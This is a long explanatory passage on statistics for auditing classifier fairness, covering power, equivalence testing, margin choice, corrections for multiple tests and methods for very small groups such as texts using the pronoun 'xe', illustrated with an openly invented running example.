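| Ordinary interval for the gap between two groups of fixed size | 1,300 |

Using the realistic variance removes more than two thirds of the total. Replacing the bound with a bell curve, which is accurate for samples this large, halves the remainder. The last step removes some variation that arises only if the number of sentences in each group is random.

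The 1,300 sentences are too few for a well-powered test, though. A true gap of 5 points would be significant only half the time, and 80% power would require about 2,650 sentences. WinoBias has more than that. Its smallest detectable gap would be about 4.6 points, less than half of Ethayarajh's figure, if its sentences were independent, but that is doubtful because many share occupations.

Ethayarajh acknowledged that tighter intervals might exist but predicted that the data sets would still be too small to detect small biases. The prediction holds, because even by the ordinary sample-size formula, detecting a difference between error rates of 30% and 28% takes about 16,000 sentences in total.

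### Exaggerated gaps in small studies

Low power is a general problem in language research. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined the test sets researchers used to show that new models were better than old ones. For SST-2, a sentiment test with 1,821 items, they estimated that a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.02 points for the comparison to have 80% power. Papers claimed an average improvement of 0.57 points on this test. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they collected from a popular group of language tests had adequate power. Studies with human raters had similar problems, and 69% of those they surveyed used 100 items or fewer.

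A low-powered test can also mislead when its result is significant, because it tends to exaggerate the difference. Card and colleagues give an example with 500 test items, on which two models agree 90% of the time and one is truly 2 points more accurate. The test has about 25% power, and the significant differences it finds average almost 4 points, or 1.9 times the true difference. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and significant differences average only 1.1 times the true difference.

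The running example has the same problem. With 300 and 700 texts, only measured gaps above 6.3 points are significant. If the true gap is 5 points, any significant result must therefore exaggerate it, showing a gap of about 8.4 points on average. The tester's measured gap of 7 points is only just above the threshold, so the true gap may well be smaller.

If the true gap is very small, a significant result may be in the wrong direction. With a true gap of 1 point, about 6% of samples would give a significant difference, and nearly one in five of those would wrongly show more errors for the male group.

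Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, which also works for designs that have no simple formula. The tester assumes a true error rate for each of the two pronoun groups, has a computer generate thousands of artificial test sets, and runs the planned test on each. The estimated power is the share of these tests that give a significant result in the right direction. If texts are clustered by author, the simulation can give each artificial author a different error rate. Trying several plausible gaps is better than trying one, because the tester doesn't know the true gap.

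### Whether bias studies now report power

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers published between 2018 and 2024 that introduced tests for language models. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rest are unlikely to include a power calculation.

Some recent bias studies do better. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that models don't mention when they explain their decisions, reports the smallest effects it could detect with 80% power. The 52 biases it found averaged 3.4 points, and it gives a 95% interval for each. Seventeen of the intervals include zero. The study tested pairs of inputs but used an interval formula for independent groups, which probably made many of the intervals wider than necessary.

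Others mention power only as a limitation. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), which compares models' views of women and men across languages, warns that 16 questionnaire items are too few for some of its comparisons. Such a warning is useful, but reporting the smallest detectable gap would be more useful. In Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues' neutral group, for example, that gap was about 13 points. Reporting this figure next to the p-value of 0.49 would show readers how little the result ruled out.

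### Power computed from the measured gap

After a non-significant result, some researchers calculate the power of their test by assuming that the true gap equals the measured one. The female group and the *they* group differ by 6 points, with a p-value of 0.07. If the true gap were 6 points, the test would have had 44% power. For the 1-point gap between the *they* group and the male group, the same calculation gives 7%.

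These power percentages add nothing to the p-values because, as Card and colleagues explain, power calculated this way is only a transformation of the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to about 50% power, and a larger p-value to less. Every non-significant test therefore looks underpowered, even a test with a huge sample that found almost equal error rates.

Calculating power after the test still makes sense if the gap is chosen without using the measured one. With 600 and 700 texts, for example, the tester had about a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points between the *they* group and the male group.

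### Testing for equality

To support a claim that two error rates are about equal, the tester can use an equivalence test. Drug regulators have long used such tests to check that two versions of a medicine work alike. The tester starts by assuming that the gap is large enough to matter, rather than that there is no gap as in an ordinary test, and looks for evidence that the true gap is smaller.

The tester must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest gap in error rates that counts as unimportant. If the margin is 5 percentage points, the tester then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the gap is below 5 points and one of whether it is above −5 points. If both p-values are below 0.05, the tester can conclude that the error rates differ by less than 5 points.

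For the *they* group and the male group, the measured gap is 1 point, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The test against −5 points gives a p-value of 0.008. The measured gap is closer to 5 points, so the test against that limit gives a larger p-value, 0.056. This is just above the threshold, so the tester hasn't shown that the error rates are equal to within 5 points. With a margin of 6 points, the larger p-value would be 0.023, and the tester would have shown that the rates are equal to within 6 points.

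A confidence interval gives the same results more quickly. Each of the two tests is one-sided at the 5% level, so the matching interval is a 90% interval. Here it runs from −3.1 to 5.1 points, which is within a margin of ±6 points but not ±5.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend equivalence tests for checking whether insurers and lenders charge some groups more. They point out that an ordinary significance test can miss even a serious gap in a small sample, while in a large enough sample any gap is significant, however trivial. With an equivalence test, a larger sample makes it easier for a fair model to pass.

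A difference can be significant without being clearly important. The 90% interval for the gap between the female and male groups runs from 1.7 to 12.3 points. The tester has good evidence of a gap, but can't tell whether it is larger or smaller than 5 points.

### Choosing the margin

Whether a result counts as showing no important difference often depends on the margin chosen. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), researchers tested whether job seekers care more about safeguards when a hiring system makes more mistakes. For one safeguard, a bias audit, the 90% interval for the change in its effect on people's choices ran from −0.009 to 0.032. The researchers had registered a margin of 0.05 in advance, so they concluded that the error rate made no important difference to the audit's effect, which they couldn't have concluded with a margin of 0.03.

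The tester should therefore set the margin before looking at the results. In the running example, someone who saw the interval first could choose a margin of 6 points and claim that the classifier treats the groups equally, while a critic could choose 5 points and deny it.

There is no generally accepted margin for error gaps. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends planning a study around a clinically important difference, but notes that acceptable thresholds for many measures are unsettled. Huang and Hooker take their margins from regulation, including a 5% price difference in a draft Colorado rule and a ratio of 0.80 between groups, a common standard for adverse impact.

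Applying a legal ratio to error rates is risky because the result depends on whether the tester counts errors or correct labels. In the running example, the classifier's error rates of 28% and 35% have a ratio of exactly 0.80, which is right at the limit. Its shares of correct labels, 65% and 72%, have a ratio of 0.90, which is comfortably acceptable.

A margin fixed in percentage points has a similar weakness. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, audited their own company's software, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment. They set a margin of 5 points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The error rates for women and men differed by −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.74 to 0.65, well inside the margin. But an interval this narrow, from at most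 7,166 cases, implies an overall error rate of about 7% or less. With error rates that low, a system could err twice as often for one sex as for the other and still fall within the 5-point margin.

It is better to base the margin on the harm that a gap would do in use. For example, the newspaper that counts negative tweets about politicians might have a classifier that misses 28% of those about men. If women and men receive equal numbers of negative tweets, and the editors will accept counts that differ by no more than 3%, the error gap can be at most about 2 points. The editors can defend that margin to readers, but a company that picks 5 points because its product will pass can't defend its choice in the same way.

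Singh and colleagues propose another basis for the tolerated difference: the unfairness of whatever the model replaces. If human readers already misjudge texts about women 3 percentage points more often, an auditor might tolerate a 3-point gap from a classifier. This comparison shows whether the model makes matters worse, but it makes the existing unfairness the standard.

Developers benefit from a wide margin, so they shouldn't be the only ones to choose it. A regulator or customer can set it, preferably after asking the people the errors would affect.

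### Whether any model could pass

Critics may object that requiring proof of equality would fail every model. The running example strongly supports this objection. If the classifier's true error rate were 28.5% for every pronoun, it would have only a 27% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, given 600 and 700 texts in the two groups. With 300 and 700 texts, it couldn't pass at all, because even if the measured gap were zero, the 90% interval would extend 5.1 points on either side.

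Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts, because a model that doesn't pass hasn't necessarily failed. A model passes if the whole interval lies inside the margin and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the margin, the verdict is "insufficient information", and the auditor collects more data or follows another procedure agreed in advance. With a margin of 5 points, all three pairs of groups in the running example get this verdict, including the pair with a significant difference.

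A fair model can pass an equivalence test if the test set is large enough. A classifier with an error rate of 28.5% in both groups would have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin if each group had about 1,400 texts, which is close to the number needed to detect a 5-point gap. The newspaper's 2-point margin would require about 8,700 texts per group. Selvaraj and colleagues' software passed the test for sex with a few thousand cases.

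Their result for race shows how the two approaches can be confused. The 95% interval ran from −4.82 to 3.68 points, inside the margin, but they called the evidence inconclusive because the test had only 51% power to find a 5-point gap. That seems too cautious. An interval's width already reflects the sample size, so an interval inside the margin is evidence of equality regardless of the test's power.

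The choice of test also affects developers' incentive to collect data. If a model passes whenever nobody finds a significant difference, a developer does best with a small test set. A model can't pass an equivalence test on a small test set, so the developer has a reason to collect more data. Huang and Hooker think the firm should bear this burden of proof.

It is reasonable to require a firm to prove its claim that its model is fair, but an outside critic who claims that the model is unfair should have to prove that. Singh and colleagues likewise recommend the usual test for external audits, where a significant result is evidence of unfairness, and suggest that companies checking their own models may prefer to swap the hypotheses.

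More data isn't always available, especially for neopronouns. When a test can't establish a gap for a group, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting the raw difference, its interval, the group's size and the smallest detectable effect. It also recommends describing the group as "unresolved" instead of "fair".

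## Comparing several groups when some are very small

Comparing three pronoun groups in pairs takes three tests, and each can produce a false alarm, meaning a significant difference between groups whose true error rates are equal. At the 0.05 level, a single test of two such groups has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Three independent tests would have a 14% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95³). The tests in the running example overlap, because each group appears in two of them, and this lowers the chance to about 12%.

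The number of false alarms grows with the number of tests. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that 60 tests at the 0.05 level produce about three false alarms when there is no real effect to find. A tool like iSEA may screen several hundred words. If it tested 400 and none were related to errors, about 20 would still look significant. iSEA's random forest makes this worse because it selects words associated with errors, and the tool then tests those words on the same texts. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), another search tool, SliceLine, had "severely inflated" false-positive rates at one of its settings.

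### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even if the tests overlap.

In the running example, the smallest of the three p-values is 0.03, for the 7-point gap between the female and male groups. This is above 0.0167, the threshold after correcting for comparing every pair, so the gap is no longer significant. A single test of whether all three error rates are equal is also not significant, with a p-value of about 0.08.

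The tester can avoid the correction by deciding beforehand to compare only the female and male groups. A tester who compares every pair and reports only the largest gap still needs it. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, highlights the largest gap between any two groups but tests all the pairs, because the largest gap was selected for being extreme. It uses Holm's version of the correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. This gives the same protection as Bonferroni's version and sometimes finds more differences.

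Tests with stricter thresholds miss more real gaps. If the true gap between the female and male groups is 7 points, the ordinary test has 58% power. With the Bonferroni correction, power falls to 41% for three tests and about 5% for 400.

Testers who screen many words may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 400 words really are linked to errors and the tests have 80% power. Without a correction, the tester would flag about 16 of those words and 19 of the other 380, so more than half of the flagged words would be false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to audits of many groups, keeps this share below a chosen level, such as 5%:

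1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*.
3. Flag the *k* results with the smallest p-values.

Suppose ten words have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and five values above 0.2. Five are significant at the 0.05 level without a correction, four with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and one with Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005. In the running example, none of the three pairs is significant with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

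The right correction depends on how the flagged results will be used. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying a violation, where a false accusation is harmful, from early screening, where missing a problem may be worse than raising an extra warning. Giving Bob a list of words to look into is screening, but a public claim that a product is biased against women needs the stricter standard used for certifying a violation.

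### Confirming a suspicion on new texts

Bob thought of gender only after he saw that the model did badly on tweets with many pronouns. Testing that idea on the same tweets is partly circular, because the pattern he saw may have been due to chance. No simple formula corrects for this, since nobody can count the ideas Bob would have tried if the tweets had looked different.

The remedy is to write down the suspected difference and test it on new texts. If a tool produces 20 false alarms from 400 words, only about one of the 20 will be significant again when retested, and it is as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the same one, while real differences will reappear more often.

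A tester who can't get new texts can explore one half of the test set and keep the other half for confirmation. But if the full set has 150 texts with female pronouns and 350 with male ones, splitting it reduces the power to find a 7-point gap from 58% to about 33%.

### Why summary measures exaggerate gaps

With many groups, testers often want one number for how much the error rates differ. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six such measures, including the largest rate minus the smallest, the average distance from the mean, and the variance. All six were too high on average.

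Each measured error rate is the true rate plus sampling error, and the sampling errors spread the measured rates further apart. For the variance, the size of the effect is known exactly:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The gap between the highest and lowest error rates is too large for a related reason. The group with the highest rate tends to be one whose sample happened to contain many errors, and the group with the lowest rate tends to be one whose sample happened to contain few.

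Chance produces the largest differences in measured error rates when a group is very small. Suppose the true error rate is 30% for every pronoun, and a tester compares 12 texts with *xe* to 700 with male pronouns. The measured rates will differ by an average of about 11 points, in either direction, from chance alone. For groups of 300 and 700 texts, the average difference is 2.5 points. A group of 12 can't have a measured rate of exactly 30%, because three errors make 25% and four make 33%.

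Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 simulated people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from five to 150, and found that measured bias was more exaggerated when there were more groups. A model could therefore seem more biased by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands. For the same reason, a tester who splits neopronouns into separate groups will usually measure more "bias" in the same classifier.

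### Subtracting the sampling variance

Lum and colleagues subtract the known excess from the variance, using each group's estimated standard error. If the result is negative, they report zero. The table applies this correction to the running example, with and without the 12 invented *xe* texts described earlier, on which the classifier makes five errors. Variances are in squared percentage points.

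| Groups (invented data) | Largest minus smallest rate | Observed variance | Average squared standard error | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female, male, *they* or *them* | 7.0 points | 14.3 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| The same three and *xe* | 13.7 points | 39.8 | 54.1 | 0 |

Adding 12 texts to 1,600 almost doubles the largest gap and nearly triples the observed variance, but the corrected variance drops to zero. The *xe* group's sampling variance is so large that it outweighs the differences among the three larger groups, so the zero isn't evidence that the classifier treats all four groups alike. The correction is right on average, but a single result can be far off when there are only a few groups of very different sizes, so the tester should also report the corrected variance without the tiny group.

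Bootstrapping needs a further correction. Resampling adds more sampling error to what is already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract nearly twice as much from the variance estimate in each resample. They tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 runs, the 95% bootstrap intervals never included zero, with or without the simple correction. With the double correction, they included it 99.7% of the time. When true accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% across groups, the intervals included the true variance 15.4% of the time without a correction, 67.6% with the simple one and 94.9% with the double one.

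The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult data set, which contains 48,842 records from a 1994 census database, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups, the smallest of which made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero for both race and age, suggesting clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both. The data are therefore compatible with equal true positive rates but don't establish them. Lum and colleagues also warn that a small measured disparity doesn't guarantee a fair system.

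### Dropping a tiny group

The simplest way to handle 12 *xe* texts is to leave them out, as iSEA's automatic search would. So few texts provide little information about the classifier's error rate and distort summary measures, and each extra comparison requires a stricter significance threshold.

But dropping small groups can remove most of the groups a tester cares about. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups defined by gender, age and race or ethnicity have fewer than ten patients. In education, *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) also notes that small samples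 can prevent any check of whether automated essay scores are fair to some groups of test takers.

If a tester drops a group, the report should at least list it with its size. *KAISEN*, for example, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them.

### Merging it with others

Merging groups increases the sample size, but the combined error rate may not be accurate for any of the original groups. The classifier makes five errors on the 12 *xe* texts and none on the 12 *ze* texts. Together they have an error rate of 21%, with a Wilson interval from 9% to 40%. This interval is narrower than the one for *xe* alone, but the combined rate hides the difference between the two pronouns. If the *xe* texts were merged with the 600 texts containing *they* or *them*, a group that already mixes singular and plural uses, the error rate would be 29%, and the *xe* texts would have almost no effect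 on it.

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, criticise their own earlier work for merging small groups. They had checked a hospital system's COVID-19 risk model for patients who were white, Black or of "all other races", a category that included both Asian and American Indian patients. They now consider that category of little use because the model probably performs differently for the groups within it, and merging them hides this.

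Merging groups is easier to defend when they are likely to share a cause of error. For example, models often split all neopronouns into fragments, so a combined neopronoun group could show whether this splitting causes mistakes. The tester should choose which groups to merge before seeing the error rates, and should also list the counts for each pronoun separately.

### Collecting or writing more texts

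Adding more texts is the only remedy that provides more information about the small group itself. With 700 texts using male pronouns, increasing the number of *xe* texts from 12 to 120 would reduce the smallest detectable gap from nearly 40 points to about 13.

Finding more texts that use a rare pronoun such as *xe* is expensive, and a targeted search may bring in unusual ones. It can also intrude on the privacy of the few people who use the pronoun. The tester could instead pay people whose pronoun is *xe* to write texts, or replace the pronouns in existing texts with *xe*. Replacing pronouns would measure the effect of the word quite precisely, but not how the classifier handles what people actually write about someone who uses *xe*.

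### Borrowing strength from other groups

A hierarchical model uses the other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. It assumes that the groups' true error rates vary around a common average and pulls each measured rate towards that average. In a simple version, the weight on a group's own rate is

weight = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups and SE is the group's standard error. Suppose the average is 30% and τ is 5 points. The standard error for 12 texts is about 13 points, so the *xe* group's own rate gets a weight of only 12.5%, and its estimate moves from 41.7% to 31.5%. The female group, with 300 texts, has a weight of 78%, and its estimate moves only from 35% to 33.9%.

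This makes estimates more accurate on average, because it reduces random error by more than it adds distortion. Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version, a regression that predicts each group's performance from its characteristics and other data. It can still reproduce a group's own measured rate if the data support it. On two real data sets and several partly artificial ones, their estimates were considerably more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, especially for small groups. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) compares two Bayesian models for estimating accuracy gaps. The model that shared information across groups was usually no better than the other, but it avoided occasional very large errors.

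The model can hide a real difference between one group and the rest. If the true error rate on *xe* texts were 60%, the estimate in this example would average only 34%. The model's 95% interval can also be falsely reassuring. For the measured rate of 41.7%, it runs from 22% to 41%, while the Wilson interval runs from 19% to 68%. It is narrower only because of the assumption that *xe* resembles the other pronouns.

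Four pronoun groups are also too few to estimate τ, and hierarchical models are better suited to dozens. Lum and colleagues' correction gives a τ of 3.1 points for the three large groups but zero once *xe* is included. With a τ of zero, the model would assign every group the same error rate, and the classifier would look perfectly fair. A tester who uses a hierarchical model should also report the unadjusted counts.

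### Tests that adapt to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) changes the test rather than the estimate. Many audits flag a group when its gap exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 10 percentage points, whether the group has ten members or 10,000. Ferrara and colleagues flag a group only when its gap is statistically significant. They mainly compare how often a model makes a favourable decision for a group and for everyone else, but the method also works for error rates.

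Their procedure counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval with a flat prior, because the Wald interval can be far too narrow for small groups. For a group of two people in the Adult data, the Wald interval for the gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which would count as strong evidence of discrimination. The bootstrap gave the same interval, while the Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points.

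Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how extreme a small group's results must be to be significant. If 30% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group of ten needs at least six unfavourable ones. If 90% are unfavourable, even a group whose decisions are all unfavourable needs at least 35 members. Smaller groups are in what they call the "no-power" zone, where no result could reveal discrimination.

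By the same calculation, a classifier with an overall error rate of 30% would have to make at least seven errors on the 12 *xe* texts for that group's error rate to be significantly higher, and it makes five. It makes no errors on the 12 *ze* texts, which would be a significantly lower error rate than for the rest, but the difference is no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for five groups.

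### Equal standards for groups of unequal size

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) set out requirements that a fair rule for small groups would have to meet. One, "minimal justice", is that the standard of fairness must not be lower for some groups, particularly those with a history of disadvantage, than for others.

They argue that an influential rule by Kearns and colleagues violates this requirement. The rule multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data and caps the result. The 12 *xe* texts are 0.7% of the 1,612 texts in the enlarged running example. With a cap of 1 point, the classifier could get every *xe* text wrong and all the others right and still pass, because a 100-point gap multiplied by 0.7% is 0.7 points.

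Himmelreich and colleagues propose two alternatives that require the same minimum accuracy for every group. Until the data show otherwise, their "optimist" assumes that the model meets the minimum, and their "pessimist" assumes that it doesn't. The optimist's score is the lowest upper limit among the groups' 90% intervals for accuracy, and the pessimist's score is the lowest lower limit. For the three main pronoun groups and *xe*, the optimist's score is 69.5%, the upper limit for the female group. The *xe* group doesn't affect this score because its upper limit is 82%. The pessimist's score is 35%, the lower limit for the *xe* group.

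The optimist's rule might discourage developers from collecting data, as an ordinary significance test can. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this by training models on growing shares of well-known data sets. The optimist's score tended to rise as they added data, so they found no sign that the rule discourages collecting it. But the extra data also went into training, which made the models better, so the result doesn't show whether the rule would discourage a developer with a finished classifier from looking for more *xe* texts to test it on.

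### Groups too small to certify

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, which recommends the label "unresolved" for such groups, builds on Ferrara and colleagues' test. It also measures how often real gaps go unresolved. In an artificial data set, some groups had a true positive rate 15 points below that of a large reference group, and others had no gap. A standard model made the predictions, and a significance test then looked for gaps:

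| Groups | True gap | Average number of relevant cases | Share flagged as significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 105 | 7% |
| 12 | 15 points | 6 | 11% |
| 8 | 15 points | 34 | 45% |
| 4 | 15 points | 204 | 98% |

The test flagged the smallest groups with a large gap hardly more often than groups with no gap at all.

For groups below this "certification boundary", the proposal recommends collecting more data, pooling groups, or adopting policies that don't depend on significance. Where someone suspects harm, it recommends evidence about how the system reaches its decisions: the structure of the procedure, the features it uses, the causal path from group membership to the outcome, and documented practice. For *xe*, a tester could check whether the training data contained the word, how the model splits it into fragments, and whether SHAP values show that it pushes texts towards the wrong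 label. Swapping pronouns would also help.

Evidence of this kind can matter even when error rates look equal. A model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out in the results (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If it predicts better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. This method needs many examples too, so it would not work for 12 texts. A difference in how a model processes groups also doesn't prove that it makes more errors on one of them, since it may split *xe* into fragments and still label the texts correctly.

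### Whether a significance rule protects small groups

Ferrara and colleagues believe that their tests reduce false alarms and overlooked harms, especially for under-represented groups. The case for fewer false alarms is strong. On the Adult data and on COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records, a fixed threshold flagged some small groups whose gaps could easily have arisen by chance.

Acting on false alarms can also make a model worse for everyone, including the small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes models trained on 1,000 German credit records, where the tests found almost no significant gaps. Training that penalised every measured gap, significant or not, eventually made the model's probability estimates about as uninformative as a coin toss. Training that mostly ignored non-significant gaps preserved the quality of the estimates under the same penalty.

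The claim about overlooked harms is much weaker for tiny groups. Ferrara and colleagues' example is a large group whose gap is significant but below the fixed threshold. For small groups, the 11% in the table is evidence against the claim. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that its training method does little to reduce a real gap if the group is too small for the gap to be significant. A higher significance level would protect more small groups but cause more false alarms.

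A significance rule requires the same level of proof for every group, which seems minimally just, but a large group can meet it with a modest gap in error rates while a group of 12 needs an enormous one. People who use *xe* therefore have almost no protection if the developer may call the classifier fair after a non-significant result. If the developer must instead call the result unresolved and run pronoun swaps or find more texts before release, the rule guards against wrongly calling the classifier biased without treating it as fair.
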